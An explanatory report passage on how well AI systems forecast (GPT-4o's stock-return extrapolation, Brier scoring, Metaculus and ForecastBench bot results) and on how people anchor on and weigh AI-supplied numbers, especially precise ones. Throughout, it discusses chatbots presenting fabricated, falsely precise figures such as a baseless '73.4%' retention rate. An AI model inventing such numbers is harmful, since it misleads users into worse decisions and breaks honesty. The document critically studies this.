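A forecast adds a difficulty because the answer does not exist yet. A model can still work from past data. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o does this in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* They gave the model 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks by the next week's return. They repeated this for 1,283 contests in which people had ranked the same stocks.

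GPT-4o gave the most weight to the latest weeks and expected recent winners to keep winning. In these data, returns tended to reverse over short periods, so its higher rankings tended to precede lower returns. People made the same mistake, but GPT-4o extrapolated about three times as strongly by Chen and colleagues' measure.

Chen and colleagues simulated some market returns in which good months usually followed good months, and others in which good months usually followed bad ones. GPT-4o projected the latest month forward almost as strongly in the second case as in the first. Asking it to think step by step or avoid human biases made little difference. The most effective prompt, which included an explanation of the research on extrapolation, reduced the weight GPT-4o put on the latest month by about a third.

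They also provided ten years of monthly returns for individual stocks and asked for a forecast of each stock's return the next month. The forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the returns in the data averaged 1.38% and the actual outcomes averaged 1.12%. Compounded over a year, 2.0% a month is about 27% and 1.12% is about 14%. Stock returns vary so much that the gap between forecasts and outcomes could be chance in this sample of 485, but it was clearly significant in an earlier run of 10,000.

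GPT-4o's ranges were also too narrow. The low and high figures it gave for each stock should have enclosed 80% of the outcomes but enclosed 69.3%. Most of the misses were returns above the high figure, which made up 19.3% of all outcomes. Chief financial officers did far worse in an earlier survey about the stock market, where only 36% of outcomes fell inside their 80% ranges. The founder could have done better than the model by using a spreadsheet to find the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns, a range that would have enclosed 78.0% of the outcomes.

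Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and other models that are also old by now, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other models extrapolated much as GPT-4o did when forecasting the whole market. The experiment is better evidence about forecasts made when a model is given a list of numbers and writes another than about what current AI can do with more help.

### Scoring a probability

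To compare forecasters, researchers need a score for probabilities. A common one is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

The Brier score for a single forecast is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

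Suppose ten new shops open and seven break even in their first year. A forecaster who gave each shop a 70% chance scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. Another, who gave each shop 95%, scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A third, who gave 90% to the seven that succeeded and 20% to the three that failed, scores 0.019. The constant 70% forecast, like the daily 30% forecast of rain, was perfectly calibrated, but it scores much worse than the third forecaster's.

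The Brier score also removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the true chance is p, the expected score for a forecast f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and so best, when f equals p.

### What a forecasting system adds

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs tournaments for *bots*, programs that use one or more language models to answer forecasting questions without human help. The prompt for Metaculus' own bots contains the question, the rules for deciding the outcome, today's date and a summary of recent news. It also includes instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. The model writes a probability on the last line of its response, after several paragraphs of relevant evidence.

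*Search* lets a model take account of events after its training, such as last week's resignation or court ruling. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared eleven bots that used the same model with different search arrangements, and found no search provider clearly better than another.

The forecast starts from a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. If a price rose in 58 of the last 100 months, 58% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that it will rise next month, and the model can then adjust that estimate for the news. The instruction to consider what happens if nothing changes has a similar purpose, because most proposed laws, mergers and resignations don't happen by a given deadline.

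*Averaging* reduces random error. Suppose two runs of a model give 60% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, but the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the figures are 0.50 and 0.49. Either way, averaging improves the score by 0.01, the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares, such as GPT-4o's optimism about stocks. In 2025, Metaculus had its simple bots search once, forecast five times and submit a combined figure.

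A bot's maker can also use past results to correct its forecasts, for example by lowering the next 90% forecast if earlier ones came true only 80% of the time. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tournament results and outside research, reports that such recalibration improved bots' Brier scores (lower is better) by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It also found that, among winning bots, those with a cap on extreme forecasts tended to do better. A cap that lowers a 99% forecast to 95% raises the Brier score by 0.0024 if the event happens and reduces it by 0.0776 if it doesn't, so it improves the average score if such forecasts fail more than about 3% of the time.

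Tournament results can't show how much each step contributes, because the bots differ in many ways. One of Metaculus' simple bots came second in the second quarter of 2025, and Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered most. In spring 2026, none of its simple bots reached the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined multiple forecasts, which suggests that these extra steps have become more valuable.

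### How good the records are

Forecasting bots have improved quickly relative to professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On Metaculus' scoring scale, where zero means equal performance, the professionals' lead fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time.

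That is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The spring result, from 99 shared questions, was compatible with anything from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The tie also applies only to the best systems. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so an AI forecast can come from a system much weaker than the leaders.

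ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with unusually good results in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is old or irrelevant, and combines forecasts from several models.

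The human baseline in this comparison is weaker. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those to later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing with a "frozen" snapshot of people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts. The Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

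Another criticism concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where the current price already implies a probability. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore earn a respectable score by repeating the price. Its forecasts would still be useful, but their accuracy would come from the market.

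### The same 70% in a chat

A bot in a Metaculus forecasting tournament and a chatbot may use the same model, and both may give a probability of 70%. The tournament question has a deadline and a rule for settling it, and Metaculus records the bot's forecast and scores it alongside many others. When a chatbot gives a founder a 70% chance of breaking even in her first year, nobody has defined breaking even, and usually nobody will compare the estimate with what happens.

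She can't use the bot's forecasting record to judge a chat reply either. That record belongs to the whole system, including the news search, the repeated forecasts and the corrections, and a chat reply may involve none of them. The record also comes from different kinds of questions from hers.

A forecasting record also has to be long to show whether a system is well calibrated. If events with a true chance of 70% are independent, the share of n events that happen has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n). That is about 10 percentage points for 20 forecasts and 3 points for 200. With only 20 forecasts, chance could easily make a well-calibrated system look overconfident, or could hide real overconfidence.

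The founder can use some of the method. She could define breaking even as revenue covering all costs by a certain date, have the chatbot look for comparable shops and count how many managed it, and take the median of several forecasts from separate conversations. The resulting forecast would have no track record, but she could check the shops, the count and her own costs.

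## How far a reader's estimate moves toward the model's number

Suppose the dog-food founder thought, before she asked the chatbot, that 40% of her customers would stay for six months. She then read the chatbot's 73.4% and typed 56.7% into her spreadsheet. The invented figure would have added 167 customers to her forecast for every 1,000 sign-ups, even though she didn't accept it.

Psychologists study such shifts with two kinds of experiment. In anchoring experiments, people see a number they have no reason to believe, and any movement toward it is an error. In experiments on advice, the number comes from someone who may know the answer, so moving toward it can be sensible. A fabricated number looks like advice but carries no more information than an arbitrary anchor.

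### The wheel of fortune

The spinner questions that Valencia-Clavijo put to language models resemble the best-known anchoring experiment on people, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The wheel could stop only at 10 or 65, as Collins (2025) explains in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

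The *anchoring index* divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

As in Jhang's logarithmic version for language models, 0 means no effect and 1 means a full shift.

The index comes from a 1995 experiment by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes. In it, 53 students estimated 15 quantities without any anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers then became the low and high anchors for another 103 students, whose estimates shifted toward the anchors on every item. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) puts the typical human index at about 0.49.

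Vaccaro counts anchoring among the most robust and widely replicated findings about human decisions. It affects experts too. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarizes a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues in which legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence. Their sentences moved toward the total, even though they had thrown the dice themselves and many had years of experience.

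The effect also depends on when people see the anchor. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 289 people made eight estimates, seeing the anchor either before or after the information about the quantity. When the anchor came first, the average estimate was 51% as far from the anchor as the true value was, compared with 68% when it came afterward, so the later anchor influenced estimates less. The founder might therefore do better to read the Recharge benchmarks before she asks the chatbot for a number.

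### Why an arbitrary number has any pull

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust toward a more plausible value and stop too soon. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few multiplications, and they did not adjust far enough from the partial result.

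If people stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, and could not confirm it. In the two studies that departed from the classic procedure, anchoring disappeared. So insufficient adjustment is at best an incomplete explanation of anchoring, and even a well-replicated effect can depend on how researchers ask the question.

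The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed another explanation, selective recall, in the 1990s. Someone who considers whether a retention rate could be 73.4% thinks of reasons why it might be, such as loyal pet owners and the convenience of home delivery. Those reasons are still in mind when she makes her own estimate. A chatbot can supply such reasons in the same reply as the number.

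People may also treat the number as a hint. Collins gives the example of asking whether Elvis Presley died before or after the age of 75. A respondent might reasonably assume the questioner chose 75 for a reason. Picking the number with a wheel or dice is supposed to rule this out, but a chatbot's figure is an explicit answer to the question, so it is natural to treat it as a hint. Collins also cites Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, who argue that anchoring can be an efficient use of limited effort. For example, someone pricing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door.

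These explanations can all be partly right, but they have different practical implications. If readers moved toward the number only because they treated it as a hint, the effect would vanish once they learned that the number was baseless. The dice experiment suggests that some of it would remain.

### Measuring the weight a reader gives to advice

Research on advice usually asks people for an estimate, shows them an adviser's figure and asks again. *Weight on advice* is the share of the distance to the adviser's figure that they move:

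weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For the founder, the weight is (56.7 − 40) / (73.4 − 40) = 16.7/33.4 = 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 1 for someone who adopts it, and negative for someone who moves away from it. It is undefined if the advice matches the first estimate and erratic when the two are close, so researchers often drop such cases and cut off values outside 0 to 1.

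Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) collect typical values in *Stuck on Suggestions*. People usually move about 30% of the way toward someone else's advice. The average was about 45% in a well-known set of experiments with advice from algorithms, and 54% among family doctors who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk.

The anchoring index can be read on the same scale, because it would equal the weight on the anchor if everyone mixed their own estimate with the anchor in the same proportion. By this measure, participants gave the number from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel a weight of 0.36, slightly more than people usually give to advice. The comparison is loose because these participants had not first committed to their own estimates, but it gives little reason to expect readers to discount a worthless number heavily.

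An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 30% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21 and then saw an AI's recommendation. They did not change their answer at all in 78.6% of cases.

### How much weight a figure deserves

The best weight depends on how accurate the reader and the adviser are. Suppose that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let σh be the standard deviation of the reader's errors, which is roughly how far off the reader usually is, and let σa be the same for the adviser. If the reader gives the advice a weight w, the error in the final estimate is (1 − w) times the reader's error plus w times the adviser's. Squaring this and averaging over many estimates gives

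mean squared error = (1 − w)²σh² + w²σa²

There is no term for the product of the two errors, because independent errors that average zero have a product that also averages zero. To find the lowest point, set the derivative with respect to w to zero:

−2(1 − w)σh² + 2wσa² = 0

so the best weight is

w = σh² / (σh² + σa²)

Suppose the founder's guesses are typically off by 10 percentage points and the chatbot's by 30. The best weight to put on the chatbot's number is 100/(100 + 900) = 0.1, which lowers her mean squared error from 100 to 0.81 × 100 + 0.01 × 900 = 90. If she moves halfway to the chatbot's number, her error rises to 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 900 = 250. At a weight of 0.2, her error is the same as if she hadn't asked, and at any higher weight it is larger.

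The table shows her mean squared error with advisers of different quality. Without any advice it would be 100.

| Adviser's typical error | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at weight 0.3 | Error at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.8 | 20 | 51 | 31 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| 30 points | 0.1 | 90 | 130 | 250 |

If an adviser is as accurate as the reader, moving halfway toward the adviser's estimate cuts the reader's mean squared error in half. If the adviser is typically off by 30 points, moving halfway makes that error two and a half times as large. Moving only 30% of the way reduces the benefit of good advice but limits the damage from bad advice.

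Even the poor adviser deserves a little weight under these assumptions, but a fabricated number may not satisfy them. If a model's invented retention rates tend to be b points too high, b² must be added to σa², and the best weight falls further. The errors may not be independent either. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions (median index 0). On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less returned the anchor. If the founder mentions her 40% and gets 40% back, the reply adds nothing to her own guess.

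The formula also helps explain how a sensible reader can go wrong. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses an equivalent rule, but with *perceived* accuracy, because a reader can't observe how accurate an adviser is. If the founder believed that the chatbot was typically off by 10 points, as she is, 0.5 would be the right weight given that belief, but the belief itself would be wrong.

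### Is it a bias to follow an AI described as accurate?

This distinction matters for an influential experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022), which Collins describes and criticizes. The researchers asked online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, with help from a simple statistical model. They led the workers to believe that the model was 85% accurate, using 15 training examples chosen to match that figure. Its real accuracy on the test data was 66.5%. The researchers also reversed eight of its predictions in the main task, so it was right in only 58% of those cases.

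Workers who had 25 seconds for each case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers who had 10. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that extra time reduces anchoring, although Collins notes that the result seems barely significant.

In their other experiment, Rastogi and colleagues weakened the AI by withholding three useful pieces of information, such as how long each student studied. They again told the workers it was 85% accurate, when its accuracy was about 60%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people working without it. The researchers attributed the difference to anchoring bias.

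Collins objects that following a source described as 85% accurate is not a bias, particularly when the training examples confirm the description. To avoid any harm from the AI's mistakes, the workers would have had to ignore it. They would then have lost the benefit of its correct predictions, on which the groups with AI did much better than the group without. Measures that made workers less likely to follow bad predictions also made them less likely to follow good ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The pass-or-fail format also makes it impossible to distinguish someone who adjusts too little from someone who defers to the AI unless there is a clear reason not to.

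The objection to the word "bias" is convincing, because the workers used the information they had, which the researchers had made false. But their estimates were still worse wherever the AI was wrong, and a reader of fabricated figures is in a similar position. Nobody tells the founder that the chatbot is 85% accurate about retention rates, but she may infer something similar from a confidently stated 73.4% if the chatbot has answered her other questions correctly.

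Collins adds that people more often follow AI too little than too much. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The photograph experiment fits his claim. The AI's recommendations were right for 76.2% of the images, while participants' first answers were right 61.8% of the time. On average, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at 67.6% and were 73.9% confident in their own first answers, so they underrated the AI and overrated themselves. Both mistakes lower the weight that the formula gives the AI's recommendations. After seeing the recommendations, participants were right 66.2% of the time, and advice to trust AI less would have lowered that figure.

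### Weights measured with AI figures

An early experiment also found that people relied too little on the model. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions and gave them answers from GPT-3.5, a model behind the early ChatGPT. The students gave this advice an average weight of roughly a third, and would have scored better by trusting the model more. Calling the adviser an "AI chatbot" rather than an "expert" made no significant difference. Students gave more weight to the advice on unfamiliar topics, which is sensible if their own errors are larger there.

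Numerical forecasts give a more direct measure. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 university students forecast the results of city projects in a game, then revise their forecasts after seeing a recommended number. The researchers assigned these numbers and labeled each one as coming from a company's AI, the player's personal AI or a human expert. When they fitted a single weight on the recommendation to all the rounds with the same label, it was 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. When they calculated the weight for each person and averaged, the company's AI had the lowest weight, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert.

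The same choices by the same people can give a weight of 0.38 or 0.65, because the fitted weight depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast, while the average per person excludes rounds in which the two were close. The uncertainty ranges of the fitted weights overlap heavily, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer any of the three advisers. When students saw figures from both AIs at once, they gave their own first forecast only 0.35 of the weight. Readers who ask two chatbots could therefore rely less on their own knowledge than readers who ask one, even if neither chatbot has a source for its figure.

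Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who examine tissue samples professionally, most of them pathologists with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again, this time with a figure from an AI that was accurate on about half of them. In their second estimates, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first figure and 0.44 to the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.48 in the half of the cases with a 10-second countdown and 0.41 in the rest. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

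The AI reduced the experts' average error, but it also caused some new mistakes. A common genetic test needs a sample with about 25% tumor cells, so it matters whether an estimate is above or below that threshold. In 67 of 560 estimates, an expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. This change corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

The experts seemed partly able to tell good figures from bad. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But the AI probably influenced them less than the experiment suggests. Experts who ignored the AI would still give higher estimates for images with more tumor cells, as would the AI, so the two sets of estimates would be correlated even without any influence. A second look may also bring an expert closer to the truth, and therefore closer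 to the AI whenever the AI is right. The experiment had no comparison group that repeated the task without AI, so it can't separate these effects from the AI's influence.

People's ratings of an adviser are a poor substitute for measuring how far the advice moves them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation to charity with an AI or another person, or received no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but all three groups donated about the same amount.

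### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

Business forecasts are closer to the founder's situation. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Each saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues, and asked everyone for a revised forecast.

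Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. Judged at the end of the month, the revisions had made the ChatGPT group's forecasts less accurate and the discussion groups' forecasts more accurate.

The executives who consulted ChatGPT also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, while those who talked to colleagues became less likely to. The researchers treat decimals as a sign of overconfidence, which is plausible because nobody can know a share price to the cent a month ahead. But an executive may also have copied the format of ChatGPT's answer. Either way, false precision in a model's reply can carry over into a person's own forecast, and other readers may find that forecast more convincing than a round number.

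The accuracy result is limited evidence because all the forecasts concerned one stock in one month, so a single price decided which group had done better. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the more optimistic group would have been more accurate. The difference in direction is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to the groups. It also fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that GPT-4o's forecasts extend recent gains. But no group revised its forecasts without either ChatGPT or discussion with colleagues, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from each. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no current market data, which many chatbots can now look up.

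### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether the quality of an AI's numbers matters. Its 991 participants answered six questions about the end of 2023, such as the value of the ruble and the number of commercial flights on 31 December. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters. Another group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model told not to give forecasts.

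The poor assistant was much less accurate. When the researchers asked both assistants directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, the good one's answer was 20% too high and the poor one's was 471% too high. Yet users of both assistants made smaller errors than the control group. The average error, scaled to make the questions comparable, was 0.68 with the good assistant, 0.64 with the poor one and 0.89 in the control group. The difference between the two assistants' users could be due to chance.

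Much of this odd result comes from one question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Some participants seem to have given Bitcoin's price instead, and the poor assistant's high figures happened to keep people from making that mistake. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% relative to the control group and the poor one by 29%, and the difference between them was significant. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so this analysis needs to be replicated.

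Even then, the poor assistant helped on average. The formula for the best weight suggests that this is because people's own guesses were often worse, though Schoenegger and colleagues did not test this. Few people know roughly how many flights operate worldwide on a given day. If their guesses are typically off by 100,000 and the assistant's by 30,000, the best weight on the assistant is about 0.92. A bad number does the most harm to readers who could have made a decent estimate themselves. People probably know more about exchange rates, and on the ruble question the poor assistant's users did slightly worse than the control group (0.78 against 0.67).

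Bad numbers can also harm a group's combined forecast more than its members' individual forecasts. Combining forecasts doesn't remove shared errors, and people who consult the same assistant share its errors. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecast had an average error of 0.11 in the good assistant's group, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 in the poor assistant's group. The poor assistant therefore worsened the group's combined forecast, even though it improved the typical person's forecasts. With the question included, the poor assistant's group had the best median, so this finding is also tentative.

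The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether the poor assistant was better than none. The poor assistant's numbers were also not fully fabricated. A capable model produced them by distorting estimates that it could base on real knowledge of flights, currencies and migration, whereas nobody has such knowledge of the founder's future customers.

### Does it matter whether the number has a basis?

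An ideal experiment would give some readers a grounded figure and others a fabricated one, then compare how far their estimates moved. No such experiment seems to exist as of December 2026, but several recent experiments have varied a related factor.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied how often an AI assistant was right. People answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how much people still relied on it.

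When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues describe the two assistants as equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the assistants from the beginning, rather than starting out wary and learning to trust a good one, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

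The answers were choices between two options, so weight on advice cannot be calculated from the experiment. Its result about feedback still matters for invented statistics, because readers rarely get feedback on them. The founder will not learn her real retention rate until six months after her first sign-ups, and by then she may have borrowed money based on the forecast.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) varied the quality of the AI's probabilities. 300 people learned to sort images into two categories and judged how likely each image was to belong to one of them before seeing an AI's predictions. One group saw probabilities that were too cautious, another saw the same probabilities after a correction for calibration, and a third saw only the predicted category. The miscalibrated probabilities improved people's calibration, probably because people tend to be overconfident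 and seeing overly cautious probabilities moves their estimates in the right direction. Those probabilities were badly scaled, but they still had a basis because they came from a working classifier.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), by contrast, used predictions that had no basis. Participants played an investment game and then read predictions about their behavior as investors. The researchers told them that an AI had generated the predictions, but had written them themselves in advance and assigned them at random. Participants rated how valid, personal, reliable and useful the predictions seemed. No comparison group received predictions with a real basis, and the ratings don't measure how far a number would have moved an estimate.

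A bare "73.4%" looks the same whether it is grounded or fabricated, so any difference in how readers respond must come from the surrounding text, such as a named source or the steps of a calculation, which a model can also invent. A useful test would take real chatbot replies containing grounded and fabricated figures, ask readers for an estimate before and after seeing each figure, and check whether they give the fabricated ones less weight.

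## When precise figures are believed more than round ones

If the dog-food founder's chatbot had no basis for its figure, "73.4%" would be as worthless as "about 70%", but it might influence her more because the decimal makes it look as if somebody counted. In most experiments, precise numbers influence people more than round ones, although the effect depends on who gives the number and who receives it.

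### What a decimal tells a listener

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect one another to say what they know to be true, stay relevant, be easy to understand, and give as much detail as the listener needs but no more. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, apply these norms to quantities. If a friend says she will arrive "in 115 minutes" rather than the simpler "in 2 hours", the listener assumes that she knows her arrival time to within a few minutes.

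Zhang and Schwarz gave 90 students an announcement about a construction project that would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The three periods are practically the same length, but the two dates students circled were 140 days apart for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

It is sensible to trust precise figures more than round ones if people who are guessing mostly use round numbers. Suppose 200 shop owners quote a retention rate, and half of them have counted their customers. Of the 100 who counted, 80 give a decimal, compared with 10 of the 100 who are guessing. A listener is right to trust the figures with a decimal more, because 80 of those 90, or 89%, come from a count. If the guessers used decimals as often as the others, 80 of 160 such figures would come from a count. That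 is 50%, the same share as among all 200 figures, so the listener would have no reason to trust a figure more because it had a decimal.

Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information about an estimate that the person's confidence rating did not. This may be partly because people who invent a decimal risk being asked where it came from.

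A language model can add a decimal to a figure by writing two more tokens, whether or not it has a source. Models don't always add digits, and in Dai and Wang's experiment GPT-5.2 tended to give multiples of five. But a reader can't assume that a decimal in a model's output comes from a measurement.

People may even prefer precision to accuracy. Zhang and Schwarz cite a 1995 experiment by Yaniv and Foster in which the true value was $22.5 billion. 80% of participants preferred the estimate "$18–$20 billion" to "$20–40 billion", although only the wider range included the true value.

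### Better advisers and stronger anchors

Listeners also take precision as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a 2014 study by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer. Participants saw other people's answers to questions and judged those who gave figures like "2,611 miles" to be more confident than those who gave figures like "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of items in a game like *The Price Is Right*. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63, and chose which members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise suggestions.

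The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that these choices reflect an adviser's apparent confidence, which is different from expertise, and that a charlatan could use false precision to exploit this.

Anchoring experiments measure how far people's estimates move toward a number they have seen. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from a precise number than from a rounded one. Janiszewski and Uy suggest that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale. For example, someone who starts from a car price of $28,000 might adjust in steps of $1,000 and reach $25,000 after three steps, while someone who starts from $27,750 might adjust in steps of $250 and reach only $27,000.

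This finding has held up well. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful 2023 replication of one of the five studies, although it did not reproduce an interaction reported in the original paper. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, counted 49 studies published up to March 2016, all of which found that more precise anchors had a stronger effect. The absence of any failures may also mean that some unsuccessful experiments went unpublished.

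### Who gives the number

If a finer mental scale were the whole explanation, it wouldn't matter who gave the number. On the conversational account, precision should influence listeners only when they think the speaker could know the answer and is being honest.

Zhang and Schwarz tested this with 128 people, who read that a carmaker would launch a new type of car in "2 years" or "104 weeks" and estimated how long any delay would last. When the news came from the company's chief research officer, people expected a delay of 17.6 months after reading "2 years" but only 9.6 months after reading "104 weeks". When it was a rumor from a fan website, the estimates were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, using "96 hours" instead of "4 days" made no difference when the figure came from a company known for falsifying its financial reports.

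A later experiment is more relevant to chatbots because some participants got the figure from a computer. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive priced at $30 or $29.75. When the price came from a retailer, people estimated the cost at $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. Other participants chose three shops from a list and watched a program apparently look up their prices and calculate the average. Their estimates were $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, so precision had no detectable effect.

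Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people do not expect a program to follow conversational norms. If that applied to chatbots, the founder would ignore the decimal in 73.4%. But the two versions of the experiment also used different kinds of numbers. The retailer's figure was a price someone had set, while the program's was an average of three prices, which can easily end in odd cents. People may have ignored the precision because averages often look like that, and not because a computer supplied the number. The experiment was also small, with about 28 people in each of its four groups.

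A number can influence people even when they disregard its precision. Zhang and Schwarz told students that the basketball player LeBron James, fifth in a ranking of shooting percentages, had made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The extra digit raised the average estimate for the player in eighth place from 41.0% to 47.3%. It had no clear effect on estimates for the player in 108th place, presumably because a fifth of a point is little help in judging someone so far down the list. But in a follow-up, students who saw either version of James's figure put the 108th player at about 33%, compared with 42% among students who saw no figure. Rounding 73.4% to 70% might therefore weaken its influence on the founder without removing it.

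### When more digits backfire

Most of this research used people without relevant experience. Loschelder and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,320 people, many of them professionals, and found that experts can lose trust in a number that is too precise.

In one experiment, estate agents and members of the public saw a detailed listing for a house and stated the most they would pay for it. The asking price was always close to €980,000, but its precision ranged from two digits (€980,000) to eight (such as €981,218.37). Among amateurs, each additional digit raised the maximum by about €29,500. For the agents, the best-fitting curve, in thousands of euros, was

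maximum price = 481 + 101.3d − 10.55d²

where d is the number of digits. The curve peaks at d = 101.3/(2 × 10.55), or about 4.8. The agents' fitted maximum therefore rises from about €641,000 at two digits to €724,000 at five, then falls to €616,000 at eight. The amateurs' goes from about €602,000 at two digits to €779,000 at eight.

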